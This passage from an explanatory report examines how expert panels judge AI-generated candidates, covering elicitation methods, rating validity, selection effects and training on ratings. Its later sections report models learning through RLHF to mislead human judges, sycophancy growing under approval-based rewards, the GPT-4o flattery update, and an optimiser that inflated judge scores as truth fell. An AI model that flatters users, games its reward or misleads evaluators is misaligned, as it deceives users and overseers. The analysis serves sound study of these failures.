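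The clinicians then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. They are supposed to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to reach a consensus. Afterwards, each makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these mathematically.

This question could expose the problem with the lactate indicator, because it makes clinicians think about what staff already know when they order the test. But whoever writes the question has to think to include the words about recorded concerns.

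Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background information until the discussion, because experts can anchor on it even when it is irrelevant. The hospital could also withhold the generator's score and rationale until then. They also advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, rating all 200 candidates would take 10 to 14 days, while rating only the 43 disputed ones would take about three.

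In Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, experts in natural resource management took part remotely. Their pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, as one would expect from averaging alone. The more useful result is that people's own estimates improved after feedback and discussion, partly because the discussion removed ambiguities. The protocol's developers also tested it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, and report that discussion improved accuracy there too. These gains are in accuracy and not just in agreement, but most of the evidence comes from the protocol's designers.

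### Cooke's classical model

An equal-weight average gives clinician C, who could not tell flawed candidates from sound ones, as much weight as clinician A. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who have done well on similar questions. The organisers measure this with calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts do not know. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 such questions.

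For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers create four bands, and over many questions the true value should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit this pattern. If N is the number of questions, sᵢ the share of true values that fell in band i and pᵢ the share that should have, then

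D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives an approximate value. Suppose a cautious clinician answers ten questions and the truth falls in the four bands 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. D is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. If the counts for a confident clinician are 3, 2, 2 and 3, D is 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

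Experts could be well calibrated but useless if they always gave enormous ranges, so they also receive an information score for being specific:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of a broad background range that band i covers. Suppose the background range is 0 to 100 for every question. If the cautious clinician gives 20, 40 and 60, the information score is 0.56. If the confident clinician gives 35, 40 and 45, the score is 1.76.

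An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The product is 0.46 for the cautious clinician and 0.003 for the confident one, so the cautious clinician gets 99% of the weight. The confident clinician gets almost none, despite giving narrow ranges, because the truth fell outside six of the ten. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it. They then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

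The hospital couldn't apply these weights to its existing ratings with any confidence, since people who estimate quantities well may not rate well on a scale from 1 to 9. To use them, it would have to ask the panel for estimates, as in IDEA, and find calibration questions that test the relevant knowledge, perhaps about indicators that other hospitals have already tried. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding.

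There is still good reason to test experts, because Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individuals in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. It is less certain that weighting experts by their scores produces better answers to new questions.

When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. This is an easy test, because the weights already reflect the answers. For a harder test, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Performance weighting did better in 26 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

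They chose the winner by multiplying each method's calibration score by its information score. On new questions, the performance-weighted answers had only about 75% of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones, but they were about twice as informative. A hospital that is more worried about false precision than vagueness might still prefer equal weights.

Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to more studies and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 but none in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is unfair to performance weighting. If an expert did badly on the removed question, removing it raises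 that expert's score and gives them more weight in the prediction they got wrong.

That objection is sound, but it comes partly from the person who invented the model. The dispute is also hard to settle using the questions that matter, because organisers turn to experts when they lack data, and the true answers seldom become known.

### Discussion among people judging AI arguments

The evidence for these four procedures comes from fields such as medicine, natural resources and forecasting. None of the panels in the tests described above judged machine-generated candidates. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4's test items to a panel, but the panel voted only once, without discussion. The claim that these procedures would help a panel reviewing AI-generated indicators is therefore an extrapolation.

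*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, and asked people recruited online to choose between the two statements in a pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite sides. In one part of the experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate, answered alone, talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and answered again.

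People were right 52.0% of the time before reading the debate, 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after discussing it in groups, so the discussion had no measurable benefit. Group members may have had little to teach one another because they had all read the same debate. A records analyst, by contrast, could tell a panel of ward doctors something new.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers people gave before any discussion. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by people's stated confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 72 groups, in which case the weighted vote was right for two more of them. This is weak evidence for weighted voting, because the researchers calculated it from existing answers instead of running a separate experiment.

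Confidence did predict accuracy to some extent. People who gave their final answer a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The hospital could ask clinicians how sure they are of each rating and send low-confidence approvals to a second reader. This wouldn't catch flaws when clinicians are confident but wrong. Cooke's calibration questions are meant to address that problem.

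Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of one language model, after instructing some copies to start from a false belief. When the copies had to reach a consensus, 54% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% in the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they could keep disagreeing, accuracy barely changed. The result fits the advice in RAND/UCLA and IDEA not to press a panel for agreement, although clinicians don't get their beliefs from a prompt.

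### Panels that mix people and AI reviewers

In another part of the same experiment, each person discussed the question with two language models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Like a devil's advocate, the models argued for positions they had been told to take, and they may have had little to add to the debate the person had just read.

AI may be more useful as a source of objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

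GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. That comparison favours the AI reviewers, because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, which gave them reason to leave out weak ones, while human reviews averaged almost nine. The models could also have seen some of the human reviews in training, because the journals had published them.

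More important for a panel, about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had mentioned. But unlike the human reviewers, the AI reviewers often misunderstood the methods of a specialised field, lost track of material spread over several files or exaggerated minor problems. They also repeated one another more, with about 21% of criticisms overlapping between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of human reviewers.

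The hospital might therefore gain a lot from one AI reviewer and much less from a second or third. It should show the AI's objections to the clinicians after they have made their first ratings, and let them decide which objections are valid. Giving each AI system a vote would be riskier. If five clinicians reject a candidate and four approve it, three AI approvals turn the rejection into a 7–5 vote in favour, even though the three may amount to little more than one opinion.

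## Can experts tell by reading whether a candidate is good?

Often they can't, because whether an indicator or a method works usually depends on facts that its description leaves out. Reading can reveal a wrong digit or a contradiction. But in one large test, experts' scores for research ideas had little relation to the scores those ideas received after other researchers had tried them. A panel can therefore read carefully, rate independently and agree closely, and still approve a candidate that fails.

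### Agreement and validity

A rating is valid to the extent that it matches how good the candidate proves to be when someone uses or tests it. Agreement among raters doesn't measure this, because it only compares their ratings with each other.

Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent parts: the candidate's true worth, an impression that its description makes on every reader, and the quirks of the individual rater. If these have variances T, S and E, then

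correlation between two raters = (T + S) / (T + S + E)

correlation between the average of n raters and true worth = √[T / (T + S + E/n)]

The hospital could have either of these two panels of nine:

| Panel | T | S | E | Agreement between two raters | Validity of one rater | Validity of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by the same description | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
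| Individually erratic | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The individual clinicians are equally good in both panels, but the second panel's average is much more valid. A manager who judged the panels by how much their members agreed would choose the first.

Experts can agree slightly more often than chance without being right more often than chance. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its rules. Twenty-five specialists, five for each topic, predicted which method in each of 45 pairs had worked better in the papers' experiments. They read descriptions that left out the results and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

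The majority chose the better method in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Individual specialists sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's vote helps to decide the majority. The researchers call the sample challenging. It was also small, so the specialists' true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be from 35% to 63%.

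### Ideas before and after somebody tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether expert ratings of ideas match how well the ideas work in practice. In an earlier study, the team had collected ideas for new ways of prompting language models from human researchers and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts scored the ideas without knowing which came from the AI, and preferred the AI's ideas.

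For the follow-up, 43 other researchers each received one idea at random from the topics they knew. Twenty-four ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours building the method, running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, four or five per project, scored the papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from the AI or a person.

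The table gives the average scores out of 10, and the correlation (r) between an idea's score before the trial and its score afterwards:

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | r, AI ideas | r, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
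| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The effectiveness score was a prediction before the trial and a judgment of actual results after it. It fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ones, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). The other three scores also fell significantly more for AI ideas.

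The AI ideas' final scores were lower than the human ideas' on all four measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but this overstates the evidence because several reviews of one project aren't independent tests of AI ideas in general. The AI ideas lost the advantage they had on paper, but the study doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ones.

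The first reviewers were right about the human ideas on average, since the average for those ideas barely moved. But the correlation for effectiveness was only 0.02, so the reviewers had almost no success in telling which ones would work. A panel that has to choose among candidates needs to be able to tell them apart.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 24 ideas. A correlation of 0.17 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.54, and even the −0.32 for excitement could be due to chance.

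Inconsistent scoring also kept the correlations down. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed the original ratings of 98 ideas, nearly all of which had only two or three reviewers. It repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups at random, and the two groups' scores correlated at 0.26 on average for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. The usual correction for combining two halves, 2r/(1 + r), puts the reliability of the full novelty scores at about 0.42. Random error limits a score's expected correlation with anything else to the square root of its reliability, so even a perfect measure of the ideas' novelty would be expected to correlate with these scores at only about 0.64.

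More reviewers per idea would have made the scores steadier. But random errors mostly cancel out across 24 ideas, so inconsistent reviewing can't easily explain why scores for AI ideas as a group fell so much further than scores for human ones.

### What the descriptions left out

Before the trial, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that a good paper was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After the trial, nearly all reviewers took the results into account. Si and colleagues found that they also raised problems the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with established methods and high computing costs.

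A more careful reader might have found some of these problems in the proposals. Others needed a quick search. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, according to the researcher who carried out the proposal. But nobody knew whether a method would beat its rivals until someone had run it.

The lactate indicator combines these problems. A clinician can suspect the flaw from the indicator's name, but would need the hospital's records to know how often a recorded concern came before the test.

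The way people carried out the ideas might also explain part of the fall in scores. Six AI proposals called for people to judge a model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of these proposals had excited its first reviewers partly because native speakers were going to take part. AI ideas still lost 1.92 points for effectiveness when Si and colleagues left these six out. Researchers also spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas, compared with 113 on human ideas, but the reviewers found the code equally good and the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas.

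The fall in novelty scores is harder to interpret, since trying an idea doesn't change how much it resembles earlier work. Reading a full paper may have made the resemblance easier to see. But ideas that lost points for novelty also tended to lose points overall (r = 0.81), so disappointing results may have led reviewers to mark a project down on everything. If so, the later scores don't measure only an idea's worth either.

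Descriptions may still contain clues that experts miss. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and their outcomes, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It then picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, whereas it had done little better than chance before the training. On the 45 pairs that the specialists judged, it was right 64.4% of the time, which is only seven more pairs than their majority vote got right. A panel that only rates never gets this kind of feedback on outcomes. The hospital's clinicians might also improve if someone told them which of the indicators they had approved went on to work.

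### Evidence from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and all the ideas were about prompting, which is a small part of one field. A newer model might produce ideas that survive testing better, or it might describe weak ideas more convincingly. Later studies provide only indirect evidence on this.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had newer models propose improvements to two AI training tasks, and had AI systems write and run the code. The best of 50 ideas from an open model, Qwen3-235B, beat the existing solution on both tasks. But the researchers found it by running the candidates, so the result is little evidence of whether an expert could have picked it out beforehand.

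In the same study, whether an idea ran successfully depended partly on which model implemented it. On one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. A trial can therefore fail because of poor implementation even when the idea is good. The hospital could reject a sound indicator because a programmer extracted the wrong column from its records.

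AI ideas don't always score higher than human ones, either. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated and human economics research, and the AI's ideas scored 2.23 standard deviations below the human ones, while its execution scored 0.90 standard deviations below. The scores for idea and execution were nearly unrelated (r = 0.098). This suggests that a reviewer who likes the concept behind an indicator should not assume that the generator has worked it out properly, though the comparison did not test whether ratings predict results.

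### What readers go by instead

When a description lacks the decisive evidence, readers tend to rely on whatever it does contain. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) followed three evaluators through three rounds of judging answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. The evaluators favoured fluent, dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. They also seemed to look for familiar keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

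In the last round, some questions asked about things that did not exist. One asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported this.

The evaluators also confused the criteria. They marked answers down for correctness because they lacked depth, or for relevance because they were inconsistent. Simplifying the form did not stop this. If the hospital asked its clinicians to score validity, originality and usefulness separately, all three scores might reflect the same general impression.

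The study was very small, so its evidence is only suggestive. The three evaluators and the two analysts who decided what the evaluators had missed all belonged to the research team. The study didn't compare long and short versions of the same answer, so it can't isolate the effect of length. But the evaluators missed errors even though they were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment.

Technical difficulty can similarly mislead specialists. Wen and colleagues looked at pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had performed worse, and found that the experts often chose it anyway. The generator could make the lactate indicator look more rigorous by adding a logarithm and an adjustment for age, without removing the flaw.

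Familiarity also affects readers' ratings. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own recent papers. The more a hypothesis resembled their own, the more willing the scientists were to adopt it. They also rated such hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel.

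That preference may be reasonable, since the scientists had studied their own hypotheses and may have had evidence for them. But they judged the AI's hypotheses only by reading them, and the study did not test which hypotheses were true, so we can't tell from the 25,139 sets of ratings whether the scientists judged well or just favored their own ideas. In a hospital, this preference would help the lactate indicator, because every clinician knows that raised lactate is a bad sign. A sound indicator that nobody had thought of before would be at a disadvantage because it is unfamiliar.

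### When the candidate is itself a criterion

A bad research idea wastes the time of whoever tries it, but a bad indicator does further damage because people use it to judge other things. If the hospital adopts the lactate indicator, nurses will use it to decide which patients to check first, and the more closely they follow it, the more consistently they will put the wrong patients first.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much depends on the quality of such criteria. It contains 1,147 requests to an AI system, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. For each request, experts who had not seen the responses wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for a good response.

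Two annotators then judged 100 of these pairs. They chose the better response 92% of the time using the experts' criteria and 61% of the time using criteria written by a Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. When Gemini did the judging, its accuracy was 83% with the experts' criteria and 54% with the model-written ones.

Careful people can approve a flawed criterion if they only read it. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required a response to ask for the missing rate. The machine-written criteria instead checked the calculation, and so favoured a response that had made up a rate of 3%. A panel that read "Is the arithmetic correct?" on its own might well approve it, because it is a sensible question. Its weakness appears only when someone applies it to a response that calculates correctly with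 an invented rate.

Machine-written lists often left out what the experts considered essential. Five systems for generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' questions. Gemini 3 Flash judged about 57% of pairs correctly no matter how many sets of machine-written criteria it received. With human-written questions, it judged 75% correctly when given only two per request and 85% when given eight. Similarly, generating 400 candidates instead of 200 might not produce the warning sign that the hospital's generator had missed.

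The gap between 92% and 61% would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The study also had only two annotators. They never judged without criteria, so the machine-written questions may have misled them or just failed to help. The results for AI judges suggest that the questions failed to help. Gemini 3 Flash was right 56% of the time with no criteria and 58% with its own.

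The annotators also did not rate the criteria. The experiment measured the harm done by using poor criteria, but did not test whether a panel would have recognised them as poor. The hospital needs to know whether a panel can do this before it can rely on ratings of its 200 candidates.

### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

Some reviewers already have the missing evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The AI had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power to answer each question and write its own paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the AI's version as if it had been submitted to a leading conference.

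Both authors rejected the papers they read, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One objected that the AI had hand-picked the traits it studied and seemed to have chosen them after seeing the results. In the other paper, the AI tried a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". He had spent months on the same question, so he was well placed to know how much the AI had left untried.

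AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The system writing the papers responded by adding caveats when it needed to change its approach. The human experts had an advantage partly because they knew which objections were fatal. Similarly, a clinician who had built warning scores from hospital records might ask about the timing of the lactate tests before asking about the choice of units.

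Two rejections are weak evidence, though. Both reviewers co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. They judged no good AI-written papers, so their false alarm rate is unknown, and someone who rejected everything would have had the same record.

They also had more to read than a rating-only panel does. Each reviewer had a finished paper with experimental results, while the first reviewers in Si and colleagues' research had only a proposal. The authors' success may be due as much to those results as to their months of work on the question. A hospital that recruited an expert in patient records but showed them only the generator's description would be relying on expertise alone.

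## What happens when candidates are chosen or trained by their ratings?

The top-rated candidate in a long list usually got part of its rating from luck or a good first impression, so it tends to be worse than its rating suggests. This gap grows as the list gets longer. If developers then train the generator on the ratings, it will produce more of whatever reviewers rate highly, and flaws that reviewers overlook can persist or even become more common.

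### Why the top-rated candidate disappoints

Suppose that ratings and true merit both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. In standard deviations from the average, a candidate with a rating of x then has

expected merit = r × x

The highest of 200 ratings will be about 2.75 standard deviations above average. If the correlation r between ratings and merit is 0.3, the top-rated candidate's expected merit is 0.3 × 2.75 = 0.82 standard deviations above average, and it has about a one in five chance of being worse than the average candidate. A correlation of 0.3 is not especially low, since Si and colleagues found weaker ones when experts predicted how effective research ideas would be.

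| Candidates rated | Highest rating | Expected merit of that candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.82 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.70 |

The gap widens because a longer list gives more candidates the chance of an unusually lucky rating. Expected merit also rises, but going from 200 candidates to 10,000 adds only a third of a standard deviation. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the expected merit of the top-rated of 200 candidates. The hospital would need almost 30 million candidates to get the same improvement from a longer list.

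A longer list never makes the winner worse in this model, but it can if some flaws raise ratings. Suppose 4% of candidates have a hidden flaw like the lactate indicator's, which makes them worthless but raises their ratings by two standard deviations on average. A flawed candidate then comes top about 52% of the time in a list of 25 (with one flawed candidate), 83% in a list of 200 (with eight) and 97% in a list of 2,000 (with 80). A hospital that picked only the winner would do best with the list of 25.

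### When ratings train the generator

Selection leaves the generator as it was. Training on ratings changes what it proposes next, usually in these steps:

1. The generator produces candidates, and people rate them or choose between pairs.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, because people can't rate everything that training requires.
3. The developers adjust the generator so that its output gets higher predicted ratings.
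4. The adjusted generator produces new candidates, and the developers may collect new ratings and start again.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). None of the steps checks whether a candidate works, so a flaw counts against the generator only if it lowers the rating.

Suppose the hospital's first 200 candidates include 160 sound ones, 30 with slips such as a wrong digit, and 10 with hidden flaws. The panel approves 80% of the sound candidates and 20% of those with slips. It approves 95% of those with hidden flaws, because these flaws make a candidate look good. In each later round, the generator produces each type in proportion to the number the panel approved in the previous round.

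| Rounds of training | Sound | Slips | Hidden flaws | Approved | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 30 | 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 2 | 182 | 2 | 16 | 81% | 14% |
| 5 | 174 | 0 | 26 | 82% | 5% |
| 10 | 148 | 0 | 52 | 84% | 5% |

The list improves at first because training removes the slips. Then candidates with hidden flaws replace sound ones, and by the tenth round the list is worse than the original, though approval has risen throughout. The clinicians judge each type of candidate exactly as they did at the start, but they catch a much smaller share of the flawed ones because only the flaws they can't see remain.

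No real generator follows such a simple rule. If reviewers found the hidden flaws no more attractive than sound candidates, training would neither favour nor remove them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the condition for growth in a related case, the tendency of language models to agree with users whether or not they are right. What matters is the covariance, before training, between agreeing and the learned reward. For any feature that an output either has or lacks, and that a share q of outputs have, the covariance is

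q(1 − q) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

A little training on ratings makes a feature more common if outputs with it score higher on average, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, such differences in score were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### Goodhart's law and the limits of a learned reward

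Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The hospital's ratings might predict merit fairly well for the first list but poorly after ten rounds of training, even if the same clinicians apply the same standards.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens with learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model so that they had a known standard of merit. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against these imperfect copies, either by further training or by picking the best of n answers. As optimisation continued, the gold-standard score rose at first, then stalled or fell. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by a similar amount.

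How far one can safely go depends on how much rating data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which is 0 if a system's output is distributed as before and grows as the output moves away from that. Choosing the best of n outputs conventionally counts as K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 200 counts as 4.3. In their model, the average gain in true merit cannot exceed

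σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of merit, M is the number of pairs that raters compared, and p is the share of possible outputs relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

Because both quantities grow logarithmically, with ten times as many comparisons it is reasonable to choose from a list roughly ten times as long. The benefit is small, though, because doubling the largest possible gain would require increasing the number of comparisons from about 100 to about 100 million.

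Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest learned reward, a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. The experiment had no human raters, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern.

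Developers can't detect over-optimisation from predicted ratings alone. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model. Answers chosen by that model were no better than random ones, yet their predicted scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. The poor choices aren't surprising if corruption reverses a preference, because reversing half of them at random leaves no information. In a separate test, Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected.

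### Higher approval without more correct answers

To study the effect on human judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The rewards were based on human judgments or designed to resemble them. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an output came from a model before or after training.

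| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The judges spent at least as long on the later outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

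Later work casts doubt on how much this reveals about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the question-answering task never saw the passage. The language model saw so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it could learn only to sound right.

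Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the other two settings. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study probably exaggerates the effect.

The original team replied to the critique alongside *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of it published on the forum LessWrong. They argue that people short of time can't check long documents either, and that many developers cut long inputs. Their reply is a weak defence of the experiment as a model of well-run AI training, but it makes the experiment more relevant to a rating-only panel, which can't check the records either. If the hospital trained its generator on the clinicians' ratings, it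 might likewise reward descriptions for sounding right.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

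OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, and it believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests measured flattery, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

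User approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the trial was a poor test of what training on approval had done. The hospital would make the same mistake if it trained its generator on the clinicians' ratings and then judged the new version by how many of its candidates they approved. The users also judged too early. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

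This is the company's own early assessment, and the update included several changes, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

### A gain that came from the scoring rule

Yang and Shi (2026) found in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* that a faulty rule for turning ratings into scores can also create the appearance of progress. Their panel had only language models, so the study is not evidence of how people rate.

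Other language models proposed hypotheses about two large tables of machine-learning results, and the researchers could check each hypothesis against the tables. Each hypothesis stated that a change to a system would have a higher or lower effect under a particular condition. Yang and Shi wanted hypotheses that were true and surprising, and they counted a true hypothesis as surprising if the panel had given it less than a 50% chance of being true.

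At first, the panel estimated only the chance that the effect would be higher, and the remainder was taken as the chance that it would be lower. This left out the possibility of no consistent difference. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 25% chance of "higher", 15% of "lower" and 60% of no difference. The rule gives "lower" a 75% chance, so it would not count as surprising even though the panel thought it the least likely outcome. More than half of the true hypotheses were "lower" hypotheses, and none of them counted as surprising.

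The researchers then let Claude Opus read the results of 100 small experiments before it proposed ten hypotheses. The number that were true and surprising rose from 1.08 to 2.12 per run. But the share of "higher" hypotheses, the only kind that could earn credit, also rose from 27% to 53%, and this shift accounted for 1.02 of the 1.04 gained. Nobody had trained Opus on the score in this comparison; the experiments led it to propose more "higher" hypotheses.

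When the panel rated all three outcomes separately, the gain turned into a loss of 0.75. After GPT-6 Astra joined the panel, the loss became a gain of 1.42, so even with a better rule, the result depended on which models did the rating.

Yang and Shi had committed to the original rule before collecting data, and the apparent gain passed three rounds of confirmation before an outside audit found the problem. They could have caught it earlier by comparing all the true hypotheses with those that could earn credit. "Lower" hypotheses made up 54% to 57% of the first group and none of the second.

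In a separate test, an AI optimiser rewrote a generator's instructions and working steps to increase the novelty and quality scores given by an AI judge. The scores rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46% to 68%. For Opus on one of the tables, the judge's average score rose from 8.2 to 10.0 out of 20 while the share of true hypotheses fell from 90% to 42%. The new instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis as supposedly obvious to experts, and these were the kinds most often true. The test covered only one optimised system, so it shows that the damage can be large but not how often it happens.

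### Breaking the loop

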